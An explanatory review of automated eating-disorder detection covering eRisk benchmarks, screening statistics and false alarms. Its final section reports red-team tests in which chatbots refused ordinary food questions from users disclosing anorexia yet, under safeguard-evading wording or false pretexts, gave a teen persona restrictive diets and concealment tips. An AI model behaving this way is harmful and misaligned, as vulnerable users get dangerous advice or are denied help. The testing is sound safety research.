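eRisk is a yearly competition in detecting mental-health and other risks from people's writing, held since 2017 at the European conference CLEF. It ran anorexia tasks in 2018, 2019 and 2024. The organisers gave research teams the histories of Reddit users in chronological order, and the teams' systems had to decide whether and when to raise an alarm about each user. An alarm was final.

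The organisers found users with anorexia by searching Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with anorexia" and reading the matching posts to check that they were genuine (Losada, Crestani and Parapar, *Early detection of risks on the Internet*). Only an explicit mention of a diagnosis counted, so someone who wrote "I have anorexia" did not qualify. The control group consisted of other Reddit users.

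The competition scores systems on precision and recall, which are computer science's names for positive predictive value and sensitivity. F1 combines the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The table gives the entry with the best F1 in each year.

| Year | Users with anorexia | Control users | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | F1 |
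|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 41 | 279 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 2019 | 73 | 742 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 2024 | 92 | 692 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The winning system in 2018, from a team in Dortmund, found about 34 of the 41 users with anorexia and wrongly flagged only about five of the 279 controls. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2018) report in *Overview of eRisk 2018* that most systems waited for hundreds of posts before deciding. The organisers released each history in ten weekly portions, and most systems typically decided at or near the last one. The score of 0.85 therefore mainly reflects performance on whole histories, which averaged 425 posts over more than two years for the users with anorexia.

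From 2019 the organisers released posts one at a time. Scores were lower than in 2018, but the two years are not strictly comparable because both the users and the procedure had changed. Burdisso and colleagues' SS3 decided after two or three posts on average. Its most sensitive version found 92% of the users with anorexia, but only 31% of the people it flagged had anorexia (67 correct alarms and roughly 150 false ones). The system with the best F1 took more than 11 days to process 109 posts per user, while SS3 processed 2,000 in under a day on a laptop. Burdisso and colleagues suggest that some teams may have relied partly on offline or manual processing.

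The most recent winner, from the Spanish university UNED, combined several of the ideas above. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2024* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turned posts into embeddings, relabelled the training data message by message, and compared new posts with the most similar labelled ones. The system also used rules to take more of a user's messages into account before deciding. It missed about three of the 92 users with anorexia and wrongly flagged about 44 of the 692 controls.

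Another team, SINAI, trained one language model on posts by users with anorexia and another on control posts, then measured how well each predicted new text. This comparison resembles a likelihood ratio learned from data. SINAI's best version had a sensitivity of 0.92 but a positive predictive value of only 0.21. This result alone doesn't show that the method is poor, because the systems differed in many other ways. None of the anorexia entries that Parapar and colleagues describe used a language model to read a person's history and give a verdict, so the competition has no score for that design.

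### Measuring how early an alarm comes

F1 gives the same credit to an alarm after the first post as to one after the thousandth. eRisk therefore also used the Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE), which assigns each user a cost:

- A false alarm costs a fixed amount, which the organisers set at about 0.13 in 2018.
- A missed case costs 1.
- A correct alarm after k posts costs 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)).
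- Leaving a control user alone costs nothing.

The score is the average penalty over all users, so lower is better. The number o is chosen in advance, and *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) describes it as a deadline. In ERDE5, where o is 5, a correct alarm receives a penalty of 0.02 after one post, 0.5 after five and 0.99 after ten. The penalty after ten posts is almost the same as for raising no alarm. ERDE50 uses a deadline of 50 posts.

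ERDE5 can be misleading, as the 2018 anorexia task shows. A system that flagged nobody would have missed all 41 users with anorexia among the 320 and scored 12.8%. The best (lowest) score was 11.4%, and the Dortmund system with the best F1 scored 12.0%. The first portion of data from the organisers contained a tenth of each user's history, or about 42 posts for an average user with anorexia, so most correct alarms came after the deadline however quickly the system decided. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018) concluded in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* that ERDE5 was not meaningful for eRisk's depression task.

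Releasing posts one at a time did not fully solve the problem. In 2024, one system found 99% of the users with anorexia, typically after 12 posts, and scored 0.14 on ERDE5, where lower is better. Another team's entries scored 0.12 even though they found none of these users. Trotzek and colleagues had proposed measuring delay as a percentage of the user's posts, but Parapar and colleagues object that in real use nobody knows how many posts a person will write.

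The organisers have preferred latency-weighted F1 since 2019. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor, which is 1 minus the median penalty over all correct alarms. The penalty for a correct alarm after k posts is

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1)))

An alarm after the first post has no penalty, and the penalty reaches one half only at about 142 posts. The 2024 winner took a median of 14 posts to raise a correct alarm, which gave it a speed factor of 0.95 and reduced its F1 from 0.79 to 0.75.

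This measure is easier to interpret, but it penalizes delay only lightly. A warning after fourteen posts would come too late for Robin, who sent only five requests. Both measures also count delay in posts instead of days, although days presumably matter more for someone whose illness is getting worse.

In these tasks, "early" refers to a position in the sequence of posts, not a stage of the illness. Losada and colleagues accepted statements such as "In 2013, I was diagnosed with anorexia nervosa" as evidence of a diagnosis, so a user's earliest post in the collection could date from years after it. For their 2019 self-harm task, the organisers planned to use only posts written before a person first joined a self-harm forum, but the anorexia histories had no such cut-off.

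### Estimating questionnaire answers from posts

From 2022 to 2024, eRisk also set a task that came closer to measuring how ill someone was. Reddit users filled in the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (EDE-Q), a standard self-report form, and supplied their posts. Teams had to predict 22 of each person's answers on a scale from 0 to 6.

The results were poor. In the 2024 test, which had 18 users, the best system got 57% of the answers wrong, while the organisers' baseline of answering 6 to every question got 55% wrong. The systems did slightly better on average distance from the true answer, with an error of 1.87 points against 1.94 for that baseline. Their advantage was clearer on a measure that weighted rare and common answers equally, with an error of 1.64 against 1.97 for the organisers' best baseline.

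Always answering 6 did well because about 45% of the true answers were 6, which suggests that many of these users were severely affected. A test with only 18 such users can't show whether a system would recognise milder problems. The questionnaire covers only the past 28 days, but a user's posts may go back much further, and old posts can mislead a system about how someone is now. Still, the weak scores suggest that telling people with diagnosed anorexia apart from other Reddit users is much easier than working out what someone currently thinks and does about food.

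### Spanish messages on Telegram

MentalRiskES, a competition first held in 2023, set a similar task in Spanish. Teams had to identify users with anorexia or bulimia as early as possible from their messages in public Telegram groups on mental-health topics. Paid annotators recruited online read the messages and labelled the users, so the labels did not depend on anyone declaring a diagnosis. According to *Resumen de la tarea MentalRiskES en IberLEF 2023* (2023), 37 teams registered and 18 submitted results.

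ODESIA's *MentalRiskES* page, part of a leaderboard for Spanish-language AI, lists ERDE scores with the deadline at 30 messages. The best was 0.02, and the others ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. Vicomtech's three entries scored between 0.07 and 0.11, but its best ERDE5 score was 0.17, the second-best in the competition. Some of that gap arises because a later deadline reduces the penalty for delay. These scores also can't be compared directly with eRisk's, since ERDE depends on the share of users who are ill.

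In another version of the task, systems estimated the probability that each user had an eating disorder. The typical errors that ODESIA lists range from 0.19 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.19 could turn a true value of 0.4 into an estimate of about 0.6, which would trigger an alarm set at 0.5.

In one respect, this task is closer than eRisk's to the problem an assistant faces. All the users came from mental health groups, so mentioning the topic was, alone, weaker evidence of a disorder. But annotators who see only the messages would label someone who conceals an eating disorder well as healthy.

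### Newer work with language models

Recent language models have reduced the computing needed to detect several things in a text at once. In *When PCOS Meets Eating Disorders* (2026), researchers trained small open-source models (under two billion parameters) to detect body-image distress, disordered eating and metabolic problems in social-media posts about polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a common hormonal condition. The models identified the whole combination correctly in 72.0% to 75.3% of posts not used in training. The task is relevant to ordinary dieting because people with PCOS often have a medical reason to discuss weight. But the models judged single posts, so the study belongs with the designs that score each message alone.

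eRisk itself has moved towards conversation, though not for eating disorders. In a 2025 pilot task, competing systems questioned simulated users, language models trained on real people's writing to imitate their style, and decided whether they showed signs of depression. Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025) designed questioning strategies to get as much information as possible within a limited number of turns. ACL's *Call for Participation*, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics for the 2026 competition, describes a fuller version in which each simulated user has a different severity of depression and systems must estimate it. The other two tasks that year concern depression and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

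Such tests are closer to an assistant's situation because the system can ask questions instead of waiting for evidence. But a high score on simulated depression would be weak evidence that the system can detect eating disorders. A simulated user may answer frankly because its designers built the symptoms into it, while a real person with anorexia may deny them. Simulated users also don't resent being questioned, as a real person who only wanted lunch ideas might.

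### From forum posts to requests

A classifier trained on Reddit could fail on conversations with an AI assistant because people write differently to an assistant. Losada and colleagues note that Redditors often go to support communities and speak very openly about their medical condition. A person who asks an assistant for a BMI calculation may give only two numbers. Users also paste in other people's text, ask on behalf of relatives and request fiction, so mentions of eating disorders often have nothing to do with the user's own health.

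Users with anorexia in the 2024 eRisk collection had written an average of 305 posts over about 16 months, but an assistant may have only the current thread or a few stored notes. A classifier trained on months of a person's own writing may also do badly on notes written by software.

The control groups may make the task look easier than it is. To explain why systems did so much better on anorexia than on depression in 2018, Losada and colleagues speculate that fewer of the controls may have talked about the illness, and that the users with anorexia may have written about little except eating and weight. If either is right, a classifier could have scored well largely by recognising the topic, and such a classifier would flag dieters if used on an assistant. About 12% of users in the 2024 data had anorexia, which raises the positive predictive value because the share is far larger than any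 general-purpose assistant is likely to have.

The labels are a more basic problem. To enter eRisk's anorexia group, a person had to be diagnosed by a clinician, accept the diagnosis enough to repeat it, and choose to do so in public. Each step excludes people whom a detector would most need to find. Some former patients in the Leuven survey at first saw nothing abnormal in their behaviour, and at that stage they could not have written the sentence the organisers searched for. *Safer for Whom?* notes that people who do not fit the stereotype of a thin young woman are also harder to diagnose. A collection based on diagnoses therefore probably contains too few of them. The anorexia group was also not meant to cover people with bulimia or binge-eating disorder.

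If those people post on Reddit, they can end up among the controls, and the classifier then learns to treat their way of writing as healthy. At the English adult rate of 1.3%, about nine of the 692 controls in 2024 would have had an eating disorder in the past year, though Reddit's users may differ from English adults. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct. The larger danger is that someone who denies being ill scores low because she writes like the controls.

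A developer could test for this directly by giving consenting users of an assistant a clinical interview and comparing the results with the classifier's scores on their conversations. The sample would have to include people the classifier had not flagged and people who did not think they were ill, and the interviewers could not see the scores. The study would be slow and expensive, and people with the most to hide might refuse to take part, but it would measure the classifier's performance on the kinds of text and users missing from the forum collections.

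## False alarms among ordinary dieters

Even a classifier that read requests to an assistant as well as it read forum posts would flag many healthy people, because healthy dieters far outnumber people with eating disorders. The share of flags that are false alarms depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, the share of the people checked who have the condition. The SCOFF, the five-question screening test, is a good worked example because researchers have often compared its results with clinical diagnoses. A classifier reads messages instead of asking questions, so its accuracy will differ, but the calculation is the same.

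### How rarity lowers the share of correct alarms

Feltner, Peat and colleagues pooled ten studies of the SCOFF in adults for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening (*Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults*, 2022). They counted two or more "yes" answers as a positive result and estimated a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 80%.

Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 1% of them, or 100, have an eating disorder. The test flags 84 of those 100. It also flags 20% of the 9,900 people without an eating disorder, which makes 1,980 false alarms. Only 84 of the 2,064 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of about 4%. In general:

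positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table repeats the calculation for higher prevalences. The last column uses slightly better accuracy figures, 86% and 83%, from an earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | Positive predictive value | With the earlier accuracy figures |
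|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 1,980 | 4% | 5% |
| 5% | 420 | 1,900 | 18% | 21% |
| 20% | 1,680 | 1,600 | 51% | 56% |

Improving the SCOFF's specificity would raise its positive predictive value far more than improving its sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, even if the test found all 100 of the ill people, its positive predictive value would still be under 5%. Raising specificity from 80% to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 1,980 to 99 and lift the positive predictive value to about 46%, though more than half the alarms would still be false.

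Prevalence also changes with age. Beat's *Detailed overview of how many people have an eating disorder* gives a rate of 2.6% for ages 11 to 16 in England, compared with 12.5% for ages 17 to 19 in the same national survey. Feltner and colleagues included one study of the SCOFF in adolescents, which they did not pool with others. It found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 78%. With that accuracy, about 8% of alarms would be correct in the younger group and 32% in the older one. The calculation is rough, since the adolescents in the study were 14 on average, but it shows that the same score can indicate a different likelihood of an eating disorder at 13 than at 18.

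### Screening real populations

In the English adult survey, Ridout and colleagues found that 9.1% of adults screened positive on the SCOFF, equivalent to about 4.2 million people. Roughly six in seven of those results were false positives. Among people aged 16 to 24, one in five screened positive and one in forty had a confirmed disorder.

These results are bad, but better than the pooled accuracy predicts. With a specificity of 80%, the SCOFF should have flagged about 21% of English adults, including 20% of the healthy ones. It apparently flagged only around 8% of the healthy ones. This may be because most of the pooled studies recruited at universities and clinics, where people may have more symptoms. A developer therefore can't assume that a specificity measured on one group of users will hold for another.

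People can easily mistake such alarms for diagnoses. In the Centre for Mental Health's *Adult mental health survey exposes how serious mental illness is linked to* (2025), the organisation's chief executive, Andy Bell, described the increase in positive screens from 6.4% in 2007 to 9.1% as a steep rise in eating-disorder prevalence. A reviewer at an AI company could make the same mistake with a list of flagged users.

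Other studies also found many false alarms. Lähteenmäki, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2009), in *Validation of the Finnish version of the SCOFF questionnaire among young adults*, interviewed 541 people, 72 of whom had screened positive. Seven of the 72 had a current eating disorder, a positive predictive value of 9.7%. The value was 24.4% among women at general practices in a British study that Kozmér, Yin and colleagues (2026) review in *Accuracy and suitability of eating disorder screening tools for binge eating disorder*. Longer questionnaires don't solve the problem. *Further development of the 12-item EDE-QS* compared the SCOFF with two of them in a sample where 9.7% of people reported an eating disorder diagnosis, and all three had positive predictive values between 33% and 37%.

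The most relevant result for developers of AI assistants comes from a study of 162 women who sought help with dieting at a clinic in Naples. Lähteenmäki and colleagues list it among earlier studies of the SCOFF. The test's specificity was only 21%, and it flagged 79% of the women who ate normally, compared with 94% of those who had an eating disorder. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was therefore 0.94 / 0.79, or about 1.2, so a positive result barely changed the probability that a woman had an eating disorder. The study included only women with normal eating or binge-type disorders and provides no evidence about anorexia. But people who ask an assistant for meal plans probably resemble the clinic's patients more than they resemble the general public. A classifier that looks accurate across all users could similarly fail to distinguish dieters with eating disorders from those who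 eat normally.

### Repeated checks

People usually take a questionnaire once, but a classifier may check the same user every day or after every message. If its specificity is 99% and its errors are independent, about 18% of healthy users (1 − 0.99²⁰) will get at least one false alarm in 20 checks. That is nearly as many as the SCOFF flags in a single sitting at its pooled specificity. At 1% prevalence, the positive predictive value falls from 46% for one check to about 5% for 20, even if the 20 checks find everyone who is ill.

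In practice, checks on the same user are not independent, because whatever caused one false alarm is often still present at the next check. A rower trying to make her weight class keeps asking about weight until the race. A window classifier processes the same sentence in several overlapping windows, and a stored note about a diet can influence every later check.

If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 healthy users with 20 checks each will produce 200 false alarms on average, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, about 182 people receive those alarms, most of them only one. If each user's errors are perfectly correlated, ten people receive all 200. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, so fewer than 18% of users would have a false alarm, but some would have many.

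Correlation also makes it less useful for a developer to wait for a second alarm before acting. If errors were independent, waiting would reduce the number of wrongly flagged users from 182 to about 17. If they were perfectly correlated, only ten users would be wrongly flagged, but waiting would clear none of them. The developer has to count how many healthy users a classifier flags over several months to learn which case is closer to the truth, because the error rate per message doesn't show whether errors are correlated.

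### Healthy people who set off alarms

Some people are likely to set off false alarms repeatedly because their circumstances resemble an eating disorder. Someone losing weight under a doctor's supervision may lose more than a stone in three months and feel that planning meals dominates their life. They would then answer "yes" to two of the SCOFF's five questions, which is enough for a positive result. A person taking a weight-loss drug may lose weight just as quickly, and may ask an assistant how to get enough protein with no appetite.

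Athletes in weight-class sports may lower their target weights and weigh themselves often before a competition. Requests from people who fast for religious reasons also follow a calendar. A Muslim who fasts during Ramadan doesn't eat between dawn and sunset. He may ask for a filling meal before dawn, mention tiredness and want a polite way to turn down lunch with colleagues. This pattern ends with the month, but a classifier that reads only the last few turns can't detect when it ends.

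Clinicians and parents often ask about someone else's body or eating. A dietitian may calculate 20 BMIs in an afternoon, and a father may describe his daughter's missed meals in detail. A classifier that detects the topic but not whom it concerns will flag both. Flagging the father is partly right, since his daughter may be ill, but he needs advice on how to help her rather than a response written for a patient.

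People in recovery are the hardest to classify. They may mention an old diagnosis, follow a meal plan from a dietitian and describe fears about eating. Whether an alarm about them is false depends on whether the developer wants to detect current illness or a risk of relapse. Some will be glad if the assistant leaves out calorie counts, but others may resent it if the assistant brings up their history every time they ask about dinner.

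None of these circumstances rules out an eating disorder. Athletes and people who take weight-loss drugs can have one, and a user can falsely claim to be seeing a dietitian. If a developer exempted everyone who mentioned a sport or a prescription, the classifier would miss some of the people it was meant to find. An innocent explanation should lower the estimated risk, but not to zero.

### People the tests miss

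A test can flag thousands of healthy people and still miss many who are ill. In the English survey, the SCOFF missed 13 people with an eating disorder, a third of all those the interviewers identified. Ridout and colleagues take this as a sign of low sensitivity. The proportion may not apply to adults in general, given how the survey picked those 13 for interview. Some of the 13 may have had avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, in which people restrict what they eat without concern about their shape. The SCOFF has no question that would detect this disorder.

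Men with eating disorders are at particular risk of being missed. Only two of the 17 accuracy studies that Feltner and colleagues reviewed had more men than women, and many had no men. Ridout and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the SCOFF was less sensitive in studies with more men and in studies that included binge-eating disorder. A negative result is therefore less reassuring for a man, and it is harder to estimate by how much because fewer men have been studied.

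The evidence is also poor for people at higher weights. *Identifying Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults Living With Higher Weight* (2026) reviewed 32 studies and found sufficiently sensitive questionnaires only for binge-eating disorder. The sensitivity of the EDE-Q questionnaire ranged from 16% to 88%. Only one study tested a questionnaire for atypical anorexia, which has the features of anorexia except low weight. National Elf Service's *How common are eating disorders in adults seeking obesity treatment?* notes that most research on people with obesity has focused on binge eating, and raises the concern that those with eating disorders are not getting appropriate care. An assistant may congratulate a user at a higher weight on losing weight quickly when the speed of the loss is a warning sign.

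Young children are another gap. *Validated eating disorder screening tools for paediatric populations* (2025) found too few validated tests for those under 12.

Accuracy studies can miss the same people as the tests, and these may include some of the people it is most important to find. In the Finnish study, 13.4% of those who did not take part in the interview had said they believed they were fat when others called them too thin, compared with 9.1% of those who took part. A classifier could also have reasonable average accuracy while flagging too many slim young women and missing heavier men. The developer would find this only by calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group.

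### Choosing a threshold for each response

Moving the threshold trades false alarms for missed cases. When Feltner and colleagues counted only three or more "yes" answers as positive, the SCOFF's pooled sensitivity fell from 84% to 69%, while its specificity rose from 80% to 90%. Among 100,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, the lower threshold finds 840 people with an eating disorder and the higher one 690. But the lower threshold also produces 19,800 false alarms, compared with 9,900. Each additional person it finds costs 66 more false alarms. (The exact ratio is uncertain, because fewer studies tested the higher threshold.)

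Whether 66 is too many depends on what an alarm triggers. If it makes the assistant leave calorie counts out of a meal plan and ask how the user is doing, 66 healthy people get a slightly less convenient answer for each additional ill person who gets a safer one. Many developers would accept that, provided the assistant doesn't start refusing reasonable requests. If the alarm sends a message to a parent, 66 families receive a false warning, and a teenager might face angry questions over a school project on nutrition. A warning to a parent can't be undone, whereas the user can correct a gentle reply in the next message.

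A simple rule expresses the difference. Let p be the probability that the user has an eating disorder, B the benefit of the response if the user does, and C the harm if the user does not. The response does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If a gentler reply does 20 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one, it is justified when the probability of a true case is above about 5%. If a message to a parent does as much good in a true case as harm in a false one, the probability must be above 50%. These ratios are made up, but they show why the two responses need different thresholds. Robin's corrected probability of 16% would justify a gentler reply but not a message to a parent. The message can also do harm in a true case, for example if the parent is likely to respond with violence, and then no probability justifies sending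 it.

A threshold strict enough for a parental alert may identify few of the people who are ill. In the Finnish study, the SCOFF's positive predictive value reached 50% only at a threshold of four "yes" answers, which identified two of the nine people with an eating disorder. Only four people scored that high, so the 50% is very uncertain.

Researchers disagree about how useful such a test is. Fletcher (2025), in *The Extent of Eating Disorders and Comorbid Psychopathology*, questions the SCOFF's value for screening because of its poor predictive value. Lähteenmäki and colleagues suggest using it to rule out eating disorders, since 99.6% of the people who screened negative had none. However, 98.3% of everyone they interviewed had no current eating disorder, so a negative result added little. Kozmér and colleagues review work by British general-practice researchers, who argued that excess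 alarms could be acceptable if each led to further questions rather than an automatic referral. An assistant could do the same, with a low threshold for asking a question and a much higher one for involving anyone else.

### Evidence on harm from false alarms

Any choice of C is largely guesswork. Feltner and colleagues found no randomised trials up to January 2022 that compared screening with no screening and measured anxiety, labelling or stigma. They list unnecessary referrals and labelling as possible harms of a false positive but give no data on how often either occurs. The benefit B is uncertain too. They found no trials of whether screening improves health, and every treatment trial they reviewed had enrolled people who sought treatment or were referred, rather than people identified through screening.

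Kozmér and colleagues mention overdiagnosis and unnecessary medical treatment as risks of poor screening tests. They also describe an American study of four clinic staff and seven patients, in which staff worried that screening adolescents would cause stigma, take too much time and meet with distrust. The study recorded these worries, not harm to patients.

These studies are about questionnaires, which people know they are filling in and can decline. A user may not know about a classifier until the assistant's tone changes. A healthy dieter who suddenly gets a helpline number may feel accused, or may shrug it off because no person seems to have judged her. We can't tell from research on questionnaires which reaction is more common.

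## Independent tests of how assistants respond to eating-disorder cues

Correctly suspecting an eating disorder helps the user only if it changes the assistant's reply. Researchers and campaign groups have tested whether it does by posing as people with signs of an eating disorder and judging the replies. Developers run similar tests on their own models. Most of the outside tests score one message at a time and make the risk fairly obvious. They show how an assistant handles an open disclosure or a plainly harmful request, but tell us much less about how it would respond to a user like Robin, who never mentions an illness.

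### Disclosures and requests in single prompts

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, built 11,712 prompts, each combining a context with a request. Neutral contexts gave an everyday aim, such as eating well or losing weight. Risky contexts included the disclosure of an eating disorder or a misleading claim, for instance that a professional had approved the request. Neutral requests were for an ordinary meal plan or for permission to eat a particular food. Risky requests were for a severely restricted plan or for permission to eat something that isn't food.

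The researchers sent each prompt in a new conversation to three models that anyone can download: Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A program sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and answers. One of the study's authors, a clinician specialising in eating disorders, rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. She counted a reply as unsafe if it could plausibly sustain restrictive or compulsive eating or a search for reassurance, even if it carried a warning. The table shows how many replies she rated unsafe.

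| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 1 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 22% |
| Neutral | Risky | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 71% |
| Risky | Neutral | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 10 of 23 | 45% |
| Risky | Risky | 15 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 9 of 23 | 36% |

Pucci and colleagues highlight that up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts, but neither figure describes all three models. The 30% applies to Gemma and Llama, and the 68.2% is Qwen's result when both the context and the request were risky. When the context was risky but the request was ordinary, 91% of Qwen's replies were unsafe. Gemma gave no unsafe replies in any risky context. The study also reports that 44.7% of replies were safe, but that figure fits only the 208 replies that gave advice. With the 60 full refusals included,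 57% were safe.

The worst results came from risky requests in which the user had disclosed nothing. This matters for detection because people who deny or hide an illness would write this way. However, each of the three models received 15 unsafe ratings out of 21 on these requests, even though they behaved very differently elsewhere. The ratings may have depended more on the request than on what each model wrote.

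Disclosure had a large effect in the full set of prompts too. Gemma fully refused 2% of risky requests in a neutral context, but 94% of ordinary requests in a risky one. Llama fully refused 16% and 46%, and Qwen 0% and 46%. So a model might refuse to tell someone who says she has anorexia whether she can eat butter, yet answer a more dangerous question from someone who doesn't mention an eating disorder.

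Two problems make the refusal rates hard to interpret. First, going by the study's templates, ten of every eleven risky requests in a neutral context asked about eating something that isn't food. The sorting program counted a direct answer as compliance, so a model that replied "no" would appear not to have refused. Second, the rated sample doesn't match the full set. Qwen refused 70% of the prompts in the full set that were risky in both parts, but none of the 22 such prompts in the sample. Either the sample contained very different requests, or the program made mistakes that the researchers couldn't see because they developed and checked it on the same 268 replies.

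### Which details changed the answer

The name of the disorder clearly affected refusal rates, especially Llama's. Llama fully refused 82% of prompts that mentioned "anorexia nervosa", 73% of those that said only "anorexia", and 41% of those that mentioned binge-eating disorder. Qwen and Gemma also refused less often for binge-eating disorder than for anorexia, though the difference was small for Gemma. Pucci and colleagues suggest that the better-known names appear more often in training data, so models associate them more strongly with risk. If so, protection is weakest for binge-eating disorder, the most common of the three main eating disorders.

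Gender mattered mainly for Llama, which refused 67% of prompts from users who described themselves as men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people. The other two models' refusal rates varied by three percentage points or less across genders. The prompts were otherwise the same, so Llama's difference is hard to justify clinically. Its higher refusal rate for men may have protected them from harmful answers or denied them useful help, depending on what they had asked for.

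The study's conclusion about false claims is weaker, because the apparent effect comes from comparing different kinds of request. Pucci and colleagues report that invoking a professional made Qwen much more compliant. It refused 6% of those prompts, compared with 52% of prompts without a false claim. But the counts in their tables imply that every prompt with a false claim asked for a meal plan or a food recommendation. Most of the others asked for permission to eat something, which Qwen refused far more often. Among meal requests, Qwen refused about 2% when users disclosed a disorder and 6% when they invoked a professional. For Gemma and Llama, the two rates also differed by only a few points.

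A reply can also be unsafe without containing anything openly dangerous. "Food noise" usually means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. Pucci and colleagues extend the term to language in a reply that might feed such thoughts, and measure it with lists of words about calories, portions, restriction and "clean" eating. This language concerned the clinician because even replies to ordinary questions often divided foods into healthy and less healthy ones, or stressed moderation and portion size, which a vulnerable reader could turn into rules.

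Food-noise words made up about 9% of each model's text when the context and request were both neutral. When both were risky, the share fell to 3% for Qwen and to 1% or less for the other two models. Much of the fall is presumably due to refusals, which need not mention food. Still, 35% of Gemma's replies to these riskiest prompts contained diet-culture terms and 22% contained restrictive advice. Requests that mentioned calories also drew more food noise. But the word lists include ordinary words such as "fresh", "apple" and "baked", so almost any dinner suggestion would contain some, and a word count can't show that a reply made anyone's thoughts about food worse.

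The three models date from 2024 and are small compared with those behind the main commercial assistants. Pucci and colleagues chose them so that others could repeat the work, and they say the results do not evaluate paid systems. They also ran the models without the developer instructions and filters that a finished product usually has. A current assistant might do better or worse. They limited each reply to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, which may have cut off advice to seek help at the end of a long meal plan.

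Even with larger models, single prompts also can't show whether an assistant asks a useful question, remembers a warning sign or continues to take the risk into account after the user denies being ill. This test would have treated Robin's five requests as separate prompts, most of them neutral. The prompts gave no ages, so the results don't show whether the models treat teenagers differently.

### Testers posing as 13-year-olds

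The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that favours regulating AI companies, has run several tests with more openly harmful prompts. For its report *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023), the group sent 20 prompts to each of three chatbots and judged 23% of the 60 replies harmful. When it repeated the prompts with wording known to get round safeguards, the share rose to 67%.

The products differed widely from these averages. ChatGPT went from four harmful replies out of 20 to all 20, and Snapchat's My AI went from none to 12. Google's Bard went from ten to eight, so the special wording did not make it worse. Of the harmful replies, 94% included a warning or advice to seek medical help. The group's headline figure of 41% combines both rounds with a separate test of image generators, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot failed. The products have changed so much since 2023 that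 the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT again, this time with invented teenagers. For its report *Fake Friend*, researchers opened an account for "Sophie", a 13-year-old unhappy with her appearance and fixated on losing weight. They sent 20 prepared prompts in a conversation of up to two hours and followed up on ChatGPT's suggestions. When it refused, they gave a false but innocent-sounding reason for asking, and it answered. ChatGPT gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes of registering and advice on hiding her eating from her family within 25.

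Those times depend partly on when the researchers reached each question, not only on how quickly safeguards wear down. A different order could have produced the same diet plan in the first minute. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the group's conversations with ChatGPT, on eating disorders and other topics. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) describes their finding that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personal plan. Pucci and colleagues saw the same pattern in their much smaller models, and their clinician rated such replies unsafe if the advice was still usable.

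To get a failure rate, the researchers sent each of Sophie's 20 prompts 20 times through the developer interface. They judged 264 of the 400 replies harmful, or 66%, compared with 44% for prompts about suicide and self-harm and 50% for substance abuse. The repetition shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary, but 400 different prompts would give a better picture of how it answers eating-disorder questions in general. The researchers also sent the repeated prompts outside Sophie's account, so they did not test any protection that depends on a registered age. The group's own researchers labelled the replies and counted any answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour as harmful.

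The Center for Countering Digital Hate compares the 66% with its 41% from 2023 and concludes that ChatGPT had not become safer on eating disorders. The comparison can't support that conclusion because the 2023 figure also includes other companies' chatbots, image generators and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The closest 2023 figure is ChatGPT's four harmful replies to 20 plain prompts, but those prompts differed from the ones in the later test.

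The group then compared two of OpenAI's models. Futurism reports that, across all topics, GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 replies and the older GPT-4o in 52, out of 120 each. If the replies were independent, two equally harmful models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. GPT-5 gave tips on hiding an eating disorder where GPT-4o had refused. OpenAI said the test did not reflect improvements it had made in early October 2025.

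*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes another test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, this time of whether OpenAI would act on harmful replies reported through its form for European users. In September 2025, researchers posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin and held one conversation with ChatGPT about eating disorders and one about self-harm. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports they submitted.

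Academic researchers Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) also used adolescent personas to study how chatbots respond to questions about eating, weight and appearance. Pucci and colleagues object that this approach identifies risk only after the chatbot has replied. They prefer to change one part of the prompt at a time, which makes it easier to tell what altered the answer. But unlike a template, a persona can ask the loosely connected questions that a real teenager might ask.

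### Longer conversations

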